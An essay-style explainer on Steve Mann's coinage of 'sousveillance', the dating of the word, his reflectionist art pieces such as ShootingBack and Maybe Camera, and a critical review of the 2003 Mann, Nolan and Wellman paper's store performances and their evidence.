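# Steve Mann's word "sousveillance" and the 2003 Surveillance &amp; Society paper

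## What sousveillance means and when the word was coined

Sousveillance (roughly "soo-VAY-lance") means watching from below, with people recording the officials and organizations that normally record them. Examples include a taxi passenger photographing the driver and a shopper pointing a camera at the store's security guards. Steve Mann, a Canadian engineer and artist who had been wearing cameras on his body for about twenty years, put the word into print in 2001. Mann, Nolan and Wellman's *Sousveillance* (2003), a paper in the journal *Surveillance & Society*, brought it into the academic study of surveillance. The paper defines the word and reports on five outings in which performers wore cameras, projectors and screens through the streets, shops and malls of a large Canadian city.

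All three authors worked at the University of Toronto. Mann taught electrical and computer engineering and had earned a doctorate at MIT in 1997, according to the university's profile *Mann, Steve*. Jason Nolan belonged to the Knowledge Media Design Institute and Barry Wellman to the sociology department. A footnote in the paper credits Mann with inventing the apparatus and designing the outings, which the paper calls performances, and adds that he carried them out with students. The Canada Council for the Arts paid part of the cost. The paper does not specify who wrote which parts, though the passages on "networked societies", in which people move among many loose groups instead of living inside one, draw on Wellman's earlier studies.

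### The inverse panopticon

Mann and colleagues introduce sousveillance as an "inverse panopticon". The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham proposed the panopticon as a building for prisons, schools, hospitals and workplaces. Mann's *"Reflectionism" and "Diffusionism"* (1998), an article in the art journal *Leonardo*, describes the arrangement. The inmates could not see one another, but a guard in a specially designed tower could see any of them. Inmates could not see into the tower, so they could not tell whether the guard was looking or whether a guard was there at all.

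The French philosopher Michel Foucault based a theory of power on the panopticon in *Discipline and Punish* (1975), and the 2003 paper quotes the central passage. Inmates who might be under observation at any moment have to behave as if they are always being watched. In Foucault's account, this uncertainty keeps them disciplined even when the watching is intermittent or stops, because they now supervise themselves. He called the inmate's condition "conscious and permanent visibility".

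Mann and colleagues give a short history of social control. In preindustrial villages, neighbors watched each other directly. Industrial towns grew too large for that, so organizations hired hierarchies of employees to watch people in factories and prisons. Cameras, sensors and remote monitors have since taken over much of this work, and Mann and colleagues call the result "neo-panopticons". One example is the dark plastic dome on a shop ceiling. Customers cannot tell whether it contains a camera, and they cannot see who is at the other end of the cable. Mann and colleagues object mainly to this imbalance, which they compare to a customs officer being allowed to search a traveler's pockets while the traveler may not search the officer's.

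The 2003 paper's remedy is to put the instruments of observation on the individual, who can then watch the people in authority. The rest of Bentham's arrangement is harder to reverse. A guard who sees an inmate misbehave can punish the inmate, whereas a shopper who films a guard misbehaving needs a court, a newspaper or an embarrassed head office to act on the film. But the uncertainty about being watched can shift to the guard. Mann had already suggested in 1998 that a guard need only face the possibility of being seen.

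### Above, below and side by side

The word is a play on *surveillance*, which English took from French: *sur* means "over" and *veiller* "to watch". Mann swapped *sur* for *sous*, "under". The 2003 paper derives the new word from *sous* and *veiller*, and so does The SAGE Encyclopedia of Surveillance, Security, and Privacy's *Sousveillance* (2018). The Double-Tongued Dictionary's *sousveillance*, an entry in an online collection of new and unusual words, has *sous* plus *surveillance* instead. The second derivation is perhaps closer to how the word works on an English reader, who has to hear the familiar term behind it to get the point. (Foucault's book has the verb in its French title, *Surveiller et punir*, which the English title loses.)

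"Above" can refer to height or to rank. Cameras hang from ceilings and lamp posts, and the organizations that run them have authority over the people underneath. In *Sousveillance*, a later conference paper with the same main title as the 2003 paper, Mann (2004) uses both senses and broadens "sousveillance" to include recording one's own daily life. In the 2003 paper, Mann and his co-authors use rank to separate three kinds of watching.

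A taxi ride can involve both surveillance and sousveillance. When a camera in the cab photographs the passenger, that is surveillance, because an organization is observing someone who cannot observe it in return. When the passenger photographs the driver, that is sousveillance. Mann gave both examples to the *Ottawa Citizen* in November 2001, in a passage that the Double-Tongued Dictionary preserves, and added that photographing a department store clerk is "a form of sousveillance". The store is the clearer example because it routinely films its customers and usually objects when they film back. The cab driver's authority is more doubtful, since the driver may have had no say in installing the camera and sits within its range all day. Mann partly concedes this in the 2004 paper, where he remarks that someone who drives a cab one day may ride in another person's cab the next. The driver and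 the clerk each represent an organization, but photographing them doesn't capture the people who make its decisions.

The third kind is side-to-side watching between people with no authority over each other, as when one passer-by films another on a pavement. Mann and colleagues call this *coveillance*. Equality between the parties is evidently what defines it, and openness only affects whether anyone minds. They first describe a situation in which peers can see both the camera and the resulting pictures, but their next example has a concealed camera, and they still call the people in front of it "coveilled". *Coveillance* is more likely than *sousveillance* to have originated in the 2003 paper, since the earliest citation on Word Spy, a website that records new words, is the paper's own sentence introducing it.

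### The Rodney King video

In March 1991 George Holliday, a Los Angeles resident, videotaped police officers beating Rodney King, a motorist they had stopped for a traffic violation. Television stations broadcast the tape. Mann and colleagues call this "probably the best-known" example of sousveillance. They write that the uproar led to the trial of the officers, "although not their conviction", and to serious discussion of curbing police brutality.

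The paper is right that the first trial ended without convictions, but wrong about the case as a whole. In April 1992 a state jury acquitted the four officers of every charge except one against a single officer, on which it could not agree. Federal prosecutors then charged all four with violating King's civil rights. In April 1993, ten years before the paper appeared, a second jury convicted two of them, Stacey Koon and Laurence Powell, who each received thirty months in prison. The correction makes the example more useful to the paper's argument, since officers did go to prison, but also complicates it, because both juries watched Holliday's tape and reached different conclusions. A recording from below can force an institution to answer for what its staff did without determining the outcome.

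The authors call Holliday's tape "serendipitous" sousveillance because he had not set out to film the police. They say people can also plan such acts, but do so less often than organizations conduct surveillance. Their examples include customers photographing shopkeepers, citizens photographing officers who come to the door, and residents putting satellite pictures of occupying troops on the Internet. Such acts often break rules, which are often unwritten. Many countries openly forbid photographs of military bases. Large stores also tend to dislike photography, but the authors report that they had never seen a sign in one prohibiting it.

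Holliday's tape is an example of sousveillance only if the word means recording people in authority, whether or not they are conducting surveillance at the time. The paper's list of planned acts and most later uses of the word fit that meaning. Word Spy defines sousveillance as a form of countersurveillance in which people record monitoring devices and the personnel who run them, and the Double-Tongued Dictionary defines it as "the watching of the watchers by the watched". Neither definition quite fits a man filming a beating across the street from him, because the officers were not operating cameras or watching Holliday.

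### Dating the word

Mann had the idea well before the name. The *Leonardo* article, whose manuscript reached the journal in February 1997, describes wearing hidden cameras into department stores that filmed their customers but forbade photography. The article does not use the word *sousveillance*. Its terms for this include "reflectionism" (using an institution's methods on the institution itself) and "ShootingBack", the title of one of Mann's video pieces.

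The word also does not appear in a press release that Mann sent on July 17, 2001 to Politech, the journalist Declan McCullagh's mailing list on politics and technology. The release, which McCullagh sent out as *Steve Mann on World Subjectrights Day planned for December 24* (2001), asked people everywhere to photograph surveillance cameras, and the officials behind them, at noon on Christmas Eve. It would have been the ideal place to use *sousveillance* if Mann had been ready to use it publicly, but the heading was "World Subjectrights Day."

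By the autumn of 2001, Mann was using the new name. On the night of November 8, he wrote to McCullagh during a discussion of face-recognition cameras at airports and borders, and the message went out the next day in McCullagh's *Steve Mann and Surveil. Cam Players on how to watch the watchers* (2001). Mann proposed a test for totalitarianism: let ordinary citizens photograph officials, perhaps enter the faces into a database, and see whether the officials get upset. He wrote, "In my new book ... I introduce the notion of sousveillance (inverse surveillance)," and called the December event World Sousveillance Day. The book was *Cyborg* (2001), written with the Canadian author Hal Niedzviecki and published on November 13, according to a bookseller's record. On November 19 the *Ottawa Citizen* printed the taxi remark, in which Mann speaks of "what I call sousveillance".

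McCullagh's *"World Sousveillance Day" today* (2001), the announcement that circulated on the day itself, gives both names in one sentence, joined by "or", and later still refers to "World Subjectright Day". It reads like the July text with the new word added. The change was easy because the initials WSD, which Mann had used for the event's web page in July, fit both names.

These documents place the word's public appearance between mid-July and early November 2001, but they do not show when Mann thought of it. If *Cyborg* contains the word, as Mann wrote in his message, it may already have been in the manuscript when the July release went out without it, since a book takes months to edit and print. The November 8 message is the earliest citation in Word Spy, but an older one could still turn up.

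Two other dates, 1998 and 2003, have weaker support. Anyone who gives 1998 has probably confused two terms, because the 2003 paper credits Mann's 1998 article with inventing *reflectionism* and, a few lines later, explains sousveillance as a form of it. The technology newsletter Exolymph attributes the word to the 2003 paper. That mistake is also understandable, because the paper says "We call this inverse panopticon 'sousveillance'" as though naming it for the first time. But the word had appeared in a newspaper more than a year earlier, and Mann had already used it without Nolan or Wellman.

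Sources differ slightly on whether Mann was the first person to use the word. In December 2006 a member of the American Dialect Society's mailing list asked when it had arrived, having traced it no further back than a Wikipedia discussion of March 2004. The linguist Ben Zimmer (2006), in *Sousveillance*, replied that various online sources credited Mann and the book *Cyborg*. The Double-Tongued Dictionary is more careful and describes the word as "popularized by, if not coined by, Steve Mann". The phrase "if not" can mean "and perhaps even" or "though not", and the entry names no one else who might have coined it. The caution is reasonable, because *sous* and *surveillance* are common enough that somebody could have joined them earlier as a joke, but it is very weak evidence against Mann. Mann himself claimed the word twice in November 2001, and none of these dictionaries names an earlier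 user.

The *Oxford English Dictionary* added *sousveillance* in its June 2021 update. The MIT Media Lab, where Mann had been a student, reported the addition, named Mann as the coiner and explained the term as the observation of people in authority by members of the public. Holliday's tape fits that description. The dictionary dates the word to 2001. A twenty-year delay is not unusual for the dictionary, which Aronson (2021), in *When I Use a Word . . . New medical words in the OED*, describes as "constantly catching up". The same update added "chemo brain", which a San Francisco newspaper had printed in 1991.

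## How reflectionism turns surveillance back on institutions

Reflectionism, the method Mann proposed in the 1998 *Leonardo* article, uses an institution's own tools and arguments to show the people who run it their own conduct, as in a mirror. Mann used "reflection" to mean both the mirror image and the thinking he hoped it would provoke. The article explains the theory and then gives recipes in the manner of conceptual art, some simple enough for readers to try in a shop.

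### Building the mirror

The performer takes a tool that the institution uses on its customers, such as a hidden camera, a warning notice or an absent manager who can take the blame, and uses it on the staff in the same shop. The step that needs the most care is copying the institution's behavior so closely that any objection from the staff also applies to the shop's own surveillance. For example, a guard who calls a shopper's camera intrusive has to explain why the ceiling camera is not. The guard would also find it hard to object after saying that only criminals fear cameras.

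An ordinary camcorder does not mirror store surveillance well, because lifting it to the eye singles somebody out, whereas a store camera hangs in place. Mann's WearCam, a camera attached to a computer that he wore, left both hands free and gave no sign of when it was recording. He could use it to take images of guards "without violating their solitude", in the same way that the ceiling cameras recorded him. WearCam also sent the pictures by radio to computers elsewhere, so a guard could not destroy them, just as a bank robber cannot destroy a recording that the bank keeps in another building.

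Mann took part of this from the Situationists, a movement of artists and radicals active between 1957 and 1972. Their tactic of détournement moves a familiar object or image into a setting where it disturbs people and makes them question it. Reflectionism adds a target. A surveillance dome hanging in an art gallery would be détournement. Wearing the dome into a record store with similar domes on its ceiling is reflectionism, because the tool now points at the people who normally use it, and they become the audience. (Mann thanks the artist Krzysztof Wodiczko for pointing out many of the links to the Situationists, so he may have recognized part of this ancestry only after doing the work.)

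The likeness is never complete, since a shopkeeper can answer that the shop is private property and that its cameras are there to catch thieves. Mann responds to the point about thieves by saying that some shopkeepers falsely accuse customers, who therefore have good reason to carry their own "black box" recorder. He cites Latasha Harlins, a fifteen-year-old whom a Los Angeles grocer accused of stealing orange juice in March 1991 and then shot dead. The case shows the value of a recording, but not that the customer has to make it. The store's own security camera filmed the killing, and the tape helped convict the grocer.

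Mann counters the shopkeeper's property rights with "self-ownership", the idea that people might hold something like copyright in their own appearance. This principle would rule out Mann's pictures of guards as well as the store's pictures of customers. The tactic still works, because a guard who invokes the principle has conceded Mann's case. But the method is better for exposing a double standard than for deciding what the standard should be.

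### Five defenses and their mirrors

Mann lists five ways in which people who run video surveillance protect it from criticism. Each has a counterpart among his pieces.

| Defense | What it looks like in a store | Piece that mirrors it |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Operators keep the system out of open debate | Probably Camera |
| Rhetoric | Notices say "For YOUR protection" | Maybe Camera |
| Constancy | Cameras are a fixed part of the building | Cyborgian Primitive |
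| Higher authority | Clerks say the manager or the insurer requires the cameras | My Manager |
| Treating the critic as a criminal | Guards ask objectors whether they plan to steal something | ShootingBack |

Mann himself connects Cyborgian Primitive with constancy and My Manager with higher authority, and his account of ShootingBack focuses on guards who treat a question as a sign of guilt. He does not pair rhetoric with Maybe Camera, though the piece copies the wording of store notices almost exactly. He also does not pair secrecy with Probably Camera, which is a looser match. By secrecy he means that the surveillance industry avoids open debate and peer review, while the piece mirrors the narrower habit of hiding what is inside a dome.

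In ShootingBack, Mann hid a camera in a pair of sunglasses and asked store staff why their cameras were pointing at him. They usually asked why he was so paranoid, or told him only criminals were afraid of cameras. He then pulled an ordinary video camera out of a satchel and pointed it at them. The visible camera was a prop, and the sunglasses were already recording. The art historian Rhee called the piece "counterveillance" in *Mirroring Medusa* (1999), an early study of it.

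Cyborgian Primitive was more uncomfortable. Mann grew his hair through a mesh skull cap and locked it on the other side, so that he could not remove the equipment without shaving his head. He had fixed his own camera to his body, much as stores build theirs into the ceiling to avoid questions about them.

### Maybe, probably and no camera

People tended to admire Mann's electronics and miss the argument, so he looked for a version with less technology. Maybe Camera is a bulky sweatshirt with a three-by-four-inch rectangle of dark acrylic on the front. It carries a warning in large letters that, "For YOUR protection", the shirt may be sending video of the staff and their establishment to remote locations, and that all criminal acts will lead to prosecution. There doesn't have to be anything behind the acrylic. In another version, a large group wore the shirts, and one shirt contained a real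 camera, which sent its pictures to the Internet through Mann's car outside.

Probably Camera raises the odds that the wearer is carrying a camera. The wearer prepares a backpack with a dark surveillance dome facing backwards, a small computer and a motorized mount that people can steer from a public web page. The wearer then leaves the room, and an assistant rolls two dice. If the total is 2 or 3, the assistant puts a light bulb in the dome, with ballast to match the weight of a camera. Otherwise, the assistant installs a camera.

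Two dice can fall in 36 equally likely ways. One gives a total of 2 and two give a total of 3, so the chance of a bulb is 3/36, or 1/12. The other 33 ways give a camera, so the chance of a camera is about 92 percent.

When a guard asks about the dome, the wearer can truthfully say that they aren't certain what is in it and that it might be a light fixture, like the ones on the ceiling. Guards at Tower Records, the chain for which Mann recommends the piece, had told him that their domes were light fixtures. The wearer's answer is true but not candid, because the wearer knows how likely the dome is to contain a camera. The wearer also chooses not to know for certain, since the web page would show the camera's pictures if there is one. A clerk who has worked under a dome for years without asking what is in it is in much the same position.

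In the performance No Camera, filming a store and showing the footage happen on separate visits. The performer first enters with a pinhole camera and microphone in a baseball cap and asks the manager why the store is videotaping customers without permission. The performer then leaves, gets rid of the camera, and returns wearing a shirt with a flat television screen that plays the recording. By then the filming is over, so a ban on filming no longer applies. If staff say that filming is forbidden, the performer replies that there is no camera, only a television, and flips through the broadcast channels until the store reappears on "a VERY local channel".

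### My Manager and the borrowed excuse

In *My Manager*, other people direct Mann by radio while he runs an errand, such as buying a pencil. He can't stop at the magazine rack because his manager doesn't allow browsing on company time. When guards ask about his cameras, he says they are part of a company uniform and his manager requires them. Sometimes he adds that he trusts the guards himself, but that his manager is "really paranoid" about shopkeepers who make false accusations. Clerks had given him the same excuse for the store's cameras.

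If a guard still objects, Mann says that the pictures have already gone to his own manager and that he cannot erase them, and he gives the guard a Request for Deletion form. The form asks for the guard's name, social security number and reason for wanting a photograph deleted, which is more personal information than the photograph contained. The guard must also certify that the reason is not to hide criminal activity, such as chaining the fire exits shut.

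Store managers had told Mann that their head offices wanted the cameras in their stores, and head offices had cited policy or insurance. In *Existential Technology*, a 2003 *Leonardo* article, he responds by describing a life insurance policy from his own company, EXISTech, that costs one cent a year for customers who wear a camera and two cents for those who don't. Customers who choose the cheaper policy can then say that their insurance company requires the camera.

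This is funny, but it is also where Mann's imitation of the institution is least accurate. A clerk who defies the manager may lose a job, whereas Mann wrote his own orders and could cancel them. He would answer that clerks also pretend. He compares them to a used-car salesman who goes into a back room, drinks coffee, and returns to say that the manager has refused the price. A customer usually cannot tell a real order from an invented one, and My Manager puts the clerk in the same position.

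### Diffusionism

Reflectionism needs someone to object. Mann reports that guards who heard his older, bulkier equipment described as a "personal safety device" were left tongue-tied, in what he "believed was a state of deep thought". They may simply have been confused. At other times there was no reaction to interpret. Reason's *Nanny State* quotes a writer named Hrab, who visited stores with Mann and saw nobody get upset about the camera on his head or the flashes from the one on his chest. Nobody bothered them even when they photographed a sign that forbade photography. (Such signs evidently existed, though Mann and colleagues had never seen one in a large store.)

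Mann's fallback, in case reflectionism failed to raise enough awareness, was diffusionism, which means spreading wearable "Maybe Cameras" so widely that officials can never be sure they are unobserved. It relies on the same uncertainty as the panopticon and works even if nobody understands the joke. In 1995 Mann photographed himself with a group he called the SafetyNet, all wearing similar equipment. Some of the units were networked, but not all were switched on, and readers are invited in the caption to guess which. Mann suggests that such a group could keep police officers and store owners "on their best behavior at all times".

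Mann wanted to spread the cameras beyond hobbyists by making them useful, for example by helping people with poor sight or memory to recognize faces and giving directions to people who were lost. He conceded that commercial success might look like the market capturing his tactic, but replied that diffusionism was a détournement of that capture, or "détournement³". The playful notation conceals a change of aim, from the reflectionist's wish to make a store's staff doubt their cameras to the diffusionist's hope that adding more cameras will improve the balance.

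The Surveillance Camera Players, a New York group that performed plays in front of surveillance cameras, rejected that bargain. A spokesperson told Reason that "shooting back" was like arming everyone against the police, and that the group wanted "everyone disarmed, of both their guns and their cameras". The comparison is reasonable but limited, because a citizen's camera, unlike a gun, might help establish afterwards who fired first.

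### The quarrel with regulation

In the 2003 paper, Mann and colleagues present sousveillance as reflectionism applied to watching. They want the method to expose the panopticon and undercut its privileged position, and to return surveillance to something like a traditional commons, where people could see one another. The definition does not fit all their examples. George Holliday was not mirroring anything the police did when he taped the Rodney King beating, and an empty Maybe Camera is reflectionist although it watches nobody.

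Mann, Nolan and Wellman contrast reflectionism with privacy regulation, which they call "as much pacifier as solution". Their example is a proposal from the American Civil Liberties Union for legally binding rules on when cameras may operate, how long operators may keep images and who may receive them. They argue that outside bodies over which individuals have little power would still control the information under such rules. The rules might reassure the public without giving people cameras of their own.

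*Opposing surveillance*, by Brian Martin, lists five methods for calming public outrage at surveillance, including official procedures that only look fair. Legal rights can also give little protection. Khabbaz (2022), in *Unmanned Stakeouts*, reports that the US Supreme Court declined to hear *Tuggle v. United States*, leaving in place a ruling that allowed police to film a suspect's home from pole cameras for eighteen months without a warrant.

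But rules and politics can restrain surveillance in ways that reflectionism cannot. In 1996, Orlando, Florida, rejected its street surveillance system. According to *Scowl Because You're on Candid Camera*, Commissioner Randy Morris led the effort and warned that, without restrictions on their use, the cameras could spy on people in their cars and in nearby homes. Photographing the operators might have embarrassed them, but it could not have ended the program. The case also gives the "pacifier" argument some support, because Morris objected to the absence of rules, and decent rules might have saved the cameras.

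Mann's own pieces suggest that reflectionism and regulation depend on each other. The Request for Deletion form is a joke because the guard has no right to deletion. European data protection law now gives people such a right, with exceptions, and a company that wrongly ignores a request risks a fine. Mann also imagines filming a store's chained fire exits while the fire marshal watches on a web browser. The customer's footage gets the chains removed because a fire code forbids them and an official can enforce it. Mann and his colleagues are right that regulation alone leaves people dependent on whoever holds the footage, but they are much less persuasive when they treat reflectionism as an alternative to regulation.

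### Monahan's criticism

The surveillance scholar Torin Monahan made a related objection in "Counter-surveillance as Political Intervention?" (2006), which examined ShootingBack alongside the Surveillance Camera Players and two other activist groups. Monahan defined counter-surveillance as the tactical use or disruption of surveillance technology to challenge institutional power. He concluded that activists tend to "individualize surveillance problems and methods of resistance", which leaves the institutions, policies and cultural assumptions behind surveillance relatively safe from attack. ShootingBack seems to fit this description well, because one man embarrasses one guard and the camera policy stays the same. Monahan made an exception for the Yes Men, who impersonate business leaders to humiliate them publicly, because they press for institutional change.

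In a chapter excerpted in *Counterveillance* (2015), Huub Dijstelbloem doubts that the conclusion covers every case. The artist Rozalinda Borcila filmed security at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, and the authorities deported her. He argues that her project raised a political question about who is included and excluded at borders, and that citizens' surveillance of the state has long been part of democratic politics. This widens what counts as a political effect, but Borcila's deportation suggests that the airport was still fairly well insulated from criticism.

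Mann's best reply to the criticism is in *Existential Technology*, which *Leonardo* received in March 2001, before the criticism was made. Normally, Mann writes, a customer who complains about cameras is sent from the clerk to the manager and then to head office, and spends hours on hold. If the customer instead photographs the clerk and says that a higher authority requires it, the clerk urgently looks for a manager. Mann calls this a "reverse path" because the pressure travels up the hierarchy, and he says it got him face to face with senior people much faster than writing letters did. On this account, the clerk is a means of reaching the institution rather than the real target.

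Mann reports that managers came, which answers the charge that reflectionism stops at front-line staff. But he doesn't report that any of them took down a camera or changed the rule against customers taking photographs, so the charge that it leaves policy alone remains unanswered. A manager who hurries to the counter may only want the photography to stop. Mann expects many cases to reach the chief executive, but he names no executive who became involved.

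## The five performances of 2001 and what they showed

Mann's earlier pieces were mostly encounters between him and whoever was behind the counter. In 2001 he and his students staged five performances, which Mann and colleagues later reported as research. The performances took place in the streets, shops, restaurants and malls of a major shopping district in a large English-Canadian city, presumably Toronto. Hundreds of people joined in or watched each one.

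The performances followed the method of Harold Garfinkel, an American sociologist who studied unstated rules by having people break them. In one exercise, students behaved like lodgers in their own family homes, and their relatives' bewilderment and anger exposed the unstated rules the family lived by. In a shop, the unstated rule is that the store may photograph customers but customers may not photograph the store. The performers broke this rule to see who would object. They wanted to start conversations with front-line staff, and the authors did not claim to understand the stores' hierarchies.

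The authors set out five expectations:

1. Passers-by generally won't object when another ordinary person records them, if they can see both the camera and the picture (Performance One).
2. They generally won't object to a hidden camera either, if the performer wears a display that shows its pictures (Performance Two).
3. Organizations that conduct surveillance generally will object to obvious sousveillance on their premises (Performances Two and Three).
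4. Their staff will object more to the challenge to their authority than to the recording itself (Performances Three and Four).
5. Staff will often drop their objections if the recording looks like one large corporation monitoring another (Performance Five).

The authors write that they developed these expectations "in thinking about these performances", which could mean before or after the performances took place. If it was after, the results could hardly have contradicted the expectations.

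### Projectors on the street

In Performance One, the performer walked through crowded downtown streets in the evening with a computer, a battery pack and a powerful data projector aimed at the ground. The projector showed passers-by live video of themselves at their feet, along with the web address of Mann's company, EXISTech. While the equipment was off, people took little notice of it, though some asked the performer for directions. Once the address appeared, they asked things like "what are you selling today?"

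Shoppers and young people lining up for dance clubs liked product displays and disliked artistic or satirical ones. Mann and colleagues were surprised that people even approved of advertisements the computer made on the spot with passers-by as models. They conclude that the public readily accepts a device that seems to have an organization behind it. This is weak support for the first expectation, which was about ordinary people recording each other. Many passers-by took the performer for a salesperson, and Mann and colleagues concede that a performance that seems so official may be closer to surveillance than to coveillance.

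Performance Two kept the projector but used a concealed infrared camera. People hunted for the camera and seemed captivated, sometimes amused, when they couldn't find it. They paid the most attention to advertisements with their own faces in them. Some displays mixed the video with slogans such as "ADVERTISING IS THEFT of personal solitude". The performance was less well received when the performer walked into a mall. The authors report more objections in places with heavier surveillance of customers, whether the display was satire or advertising. Looking commercial had helped the performer on the street but apparently did little indoors.

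### Cameras and screens in the stores

In Performance Three, the performer wore a conspicuous camera, an ordinary Kodak digital model, on the head in addition to the hidden one. Every 19 seconds the Kodak flashed and played a loud synthetic click. People who turned toward the flash saw the new photograph on the floor beside the live video, with text such as "CAMERAS REDUCE CRIME". Guards and shopkeepers often objected.

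The performers answered with externalization, presenting the recording as outside the wearer's control. Some of their excuses were physical. The equipment had no buttons, and it kept taking pictures while the wearer explained that he couldn't stop it. Screws held the eyeglass frames to a skull frame, so the wearer could not take them off. In one variation, the performers modified the camera beforehand to "malfunction" and stick in the "on" position. Other excuses were social, such as a contract that required the pictures. A performer might also loudly tell a remote "boss" over a headset, "They seem to be objecting to having their pictures taken." According to Mann and colleagues, the negative reaction then disappeared.

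In Performance Four, the performers took hidden cameras into shops and asked staff what the dark domes on the ceilings were. Staff in one shop said they were temperature sensors, and the owner of a record store said they were light fixtures. The performers then played the recordings back to staff on flat screens. They also wore domes that might or might not have contained cameras, as in Probably Camera. Newitz's 2005 newspaper column *Free the Cameras* describes a similar recording that Mann showed at a conference. In the recording, a guard in a Sears store full of domes eventually admits to Mann that the store doesn't trust its customers.

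The 2003 paper describes a kind of truce between the performer and the clerk. If each can point to a policy that requires them to photograph the other, they can do so while discussing "the weather, sports, and working conditions". The paper does not report an actual conversation of this kind, and it does not describe how any particular employee reacted to the playback.

In Performance Five, a high-quality brochure presented the domes as expensive fashion, so that a store employee who objected to them would seem to be objecting to consumer goods. In one outing, a series of people entered an establishment wearing larger and larger domes until somebody complained. This came closer to an experiment than anything else in the series because it changed one thing at a time, but the paper does not give the size of the dome that drew the complaint.

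Some performers also wore large screens showing either live video or footage from an earlier visit, and left staff unsure which. One performer called the outfit an "invisibility suit" because a screen on the back showed the view from a camera on the front. If a guard asked about it, the performer said it protected the wearer from the store's surveillance cameras. In the authors' view, a guard who then objected to the suit's camera would also be objecting to the store's.

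Jennifer Marchand, one of the performers, told the authors that employees huddled to discuss strategy and that guards rushed over, saying they were concerned for the performers' safety. She felt like the monkey in a game of monkey in the middle between the managers and the guards, and found it hard "but exhilarating".

### "Will not", "may not" and "cannot"

The main finding is that staff were more accepting when wearers claimed less control over the camera. A wearer who *will not* turn it off is refusing, and the situation escalates, according to the paper. A wearer who *may not* turn it off is under orders, for example because the camera is part of a company uniform, and the situation stays neutral. A wearer who *cannot* turn it off has no means of removing or controlling the device, and staff usually accept this. Most staff did not object when wearers explained that they neither controlled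 the device nor knew when it was taking pictures.

Mann and colleagues compare this with Stanley Milgram's studies of obedience. In the early 1960s Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, had an experimenter order volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 went to the highest setting. The comparison fits the performer's role of doing something objectionable and attributing it to someone else's orders. It fits the guards less well, because the performer's "boss" had no authority over them. Milgram tested whether people obey an authority, while the performances tested whether people excuse somebody who claims to be obeying one.

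Perhaps any excuse would have worked because it gave the guard a way to end an awkward conversation. The invisibility suit is some evidence against this, since Mann and his coauthors say that its silly explanation helped, but less than a corporate requirement to wear the camera. It may also matter that a guard can't stop a camera screwed to someone's head without throwing the person out.

Mann's other writings make the scale look less reliable. The "reverse path" in Mann's *Existential Technology* starts with the "may not" excuse, but there the excuse escalates the encounter. A journalist who watched him use a similar line reported in Deseret News' *cyborg vision getting in touch with your technological self* that his behavior in such showdowns generally met with "hostility, confusion or resigned shrugs". The excuse may calm some clerks and alarm others, which would make a given clerk's reaction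 hard to predict.

Staff also sometimes accepted a camera when the wearer gave no excuse for it. Jewelry stores and pawnbrokers were among the businesses that had resisted the earlier performances, but Mann reports in his 2004 paper that such shops accepted a necklace with a camera dome on it, even when he told the owners that it contained a camera. He let shopkeepers try it on in front of a mirror, and many of the jewelers wanted to sell it. Nothing in his account suggests that he claimed to be under orders. The shops apparently accepted the necklace because it looked like something a jeweler would stock.

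### Privacy and solitude

When staff objected to the screens in Performance Five, the performers sometimes offered to cover them with sheets of paper. The camera could keep recording, but nobody would have to look at the pictures. Mann and colleagues use the offer to distinguish two complaints that people tend to confuse. They define *privacy* as freedom from input devices, such as cameras, that collect information about a person, and *solitude* as freedom from output devices, such as video displays, that put something into a person's surroundings. Either can be violated alone, as when a hidden camera records someone or a billboard flashes at them.

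The offer also tested the fourth expectation. Covering the screen with paper should have helped if the visible challenge bothered the staff more than the recording did, but it should not have satisfied them if they cared mainly about the recording. The authors do not report what the staff said.

### How strong the evidence is

Mann and colleagues describe reactions with words like "often", "usually" and "generally". They do not say how many stores the performers visited, how many staff they met or how many of the staff objected. A "majority" of staff could mean three people out of four or thirty out of forty.

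The authors rightly compare the flashing camera with and without an excuse. But they don't say how the performers decided when to offer one, and some guards might have lost interest anyway after the first few minutes. The only observers in the paper are its authors and performers, who knew what they hoped to see. A stronger test would have fixed the script, assigned the excuses to stores at random and had an outsider record what the staff did.

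Another problem with the link between surveillance and hostility is that ordinary security work could explain it. The authors report the most objections in casinos, jewelry stores and department stores with many cameras. Mann made a similar observation in 2004 and suggested that the people who pointed cameras at citizens were the most afraid of citizens' cameras. That may be so, but a store that pays for more cameras probably also pays for more guards, whose job is to approach people with strange equipment. Jewelers also have reason to fear that a photographer is planning a robbery, and casinos worry about cheats. The paper doesn't give the number of guards, so readers cannot tell whether the objections came from hypocrisy or ordinary security work. Heavy surveillance also did not always bring trouble. Mann reports that a number of people wore his Maybe Camera shirts in casinos without incident,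 though he wonders whether guards read shirts.

The conclusion also contradicts the results. The authors write that the "only instances of acceptance" by surveillance staff came in Performance Four, when both sides could claim to be working for distant organizations. But in their account of Performance Three, most staff accepted the camera once the wearer seemed to lack control. In their summary, they also place the "will not/may not/cannot" scale under Performance Four, although most of the evidence for it appears under Performance Three. They probably moved material between the two and missed a sentence. The inconsistency matters because the paper gives no counts, so readers have little besides the performance numbers to connect a device with a reaction.

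The authors caution in a footnote that deference to authority may set Canadians apart from Americans. They cite Edgar Friedenberg's book *Deference to Authority: The Case of Canada* and Michael Moore's comedy film *Canadian Bacon*, and add that it would be interesting to repeat the performances in other cultures. The footnote belongs to a remark about passers-by in Performance One, but the caveat applies at least as well to a guard who backs down on hearing about a "boss".

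The paper also does not discuss consent or ethics review. The performers secretly recorded employees, played the footage back to staff and told them things that weren't true. The omission is odd because the paper cites Milgram, whose deception of his volunteers became a standard case in research ethics. Mann addressed ethics review in 2004, writing that his thirty years of work with wearable devices "would outstrip a normal ethics review process" and belonged partly to the fine arts. That is a fair description of experiments on his own body, but a weaker defense for recording shop clerks, who did not choose to be in the piece and might get into trouble for what they said on tape. Mok, Cornish and Tarr (2015), in *Too much information*, argue that wearable cameras challenge the usual institutional approach to research ethics but make oversight more important.

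Mann heard a similar complaint in person. *CFP*, Reason's report from a 2005 conference in Seattle, describes a woman who identified herself as a Canadian regulatory official and condemned him after his talk. She pointed to Quebec, where people have strong rights over their own image.

### The visit to the Eaton Centre

The journalist Neil Hrab toured stores with Mann at the Eaton Centre, a large Toronto mall, on World Sousveillance Day, December 24, 2002. He expected confrontations (Hrab, 2002, *Pointing Back At Poindexter*), but nobody objected, although Mann's flashing camera was much like the one in Performance Three. The two even photographed the sign against photography to provoke a reaction, but no guard came.

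Hrab suspected that clerks in a weak economy did not want to offend a possible customer. They may also have thought the cameras were there to help with a purchase, which was partly true because Mann was trying out "Web Ramps", a system in which one person shops on behalf of a disabled person elsewhere. He went into several jewelry stores, sent pictures of gold necklaces to a friend who wanted one for her daughter, and passed her questions to the clerks.

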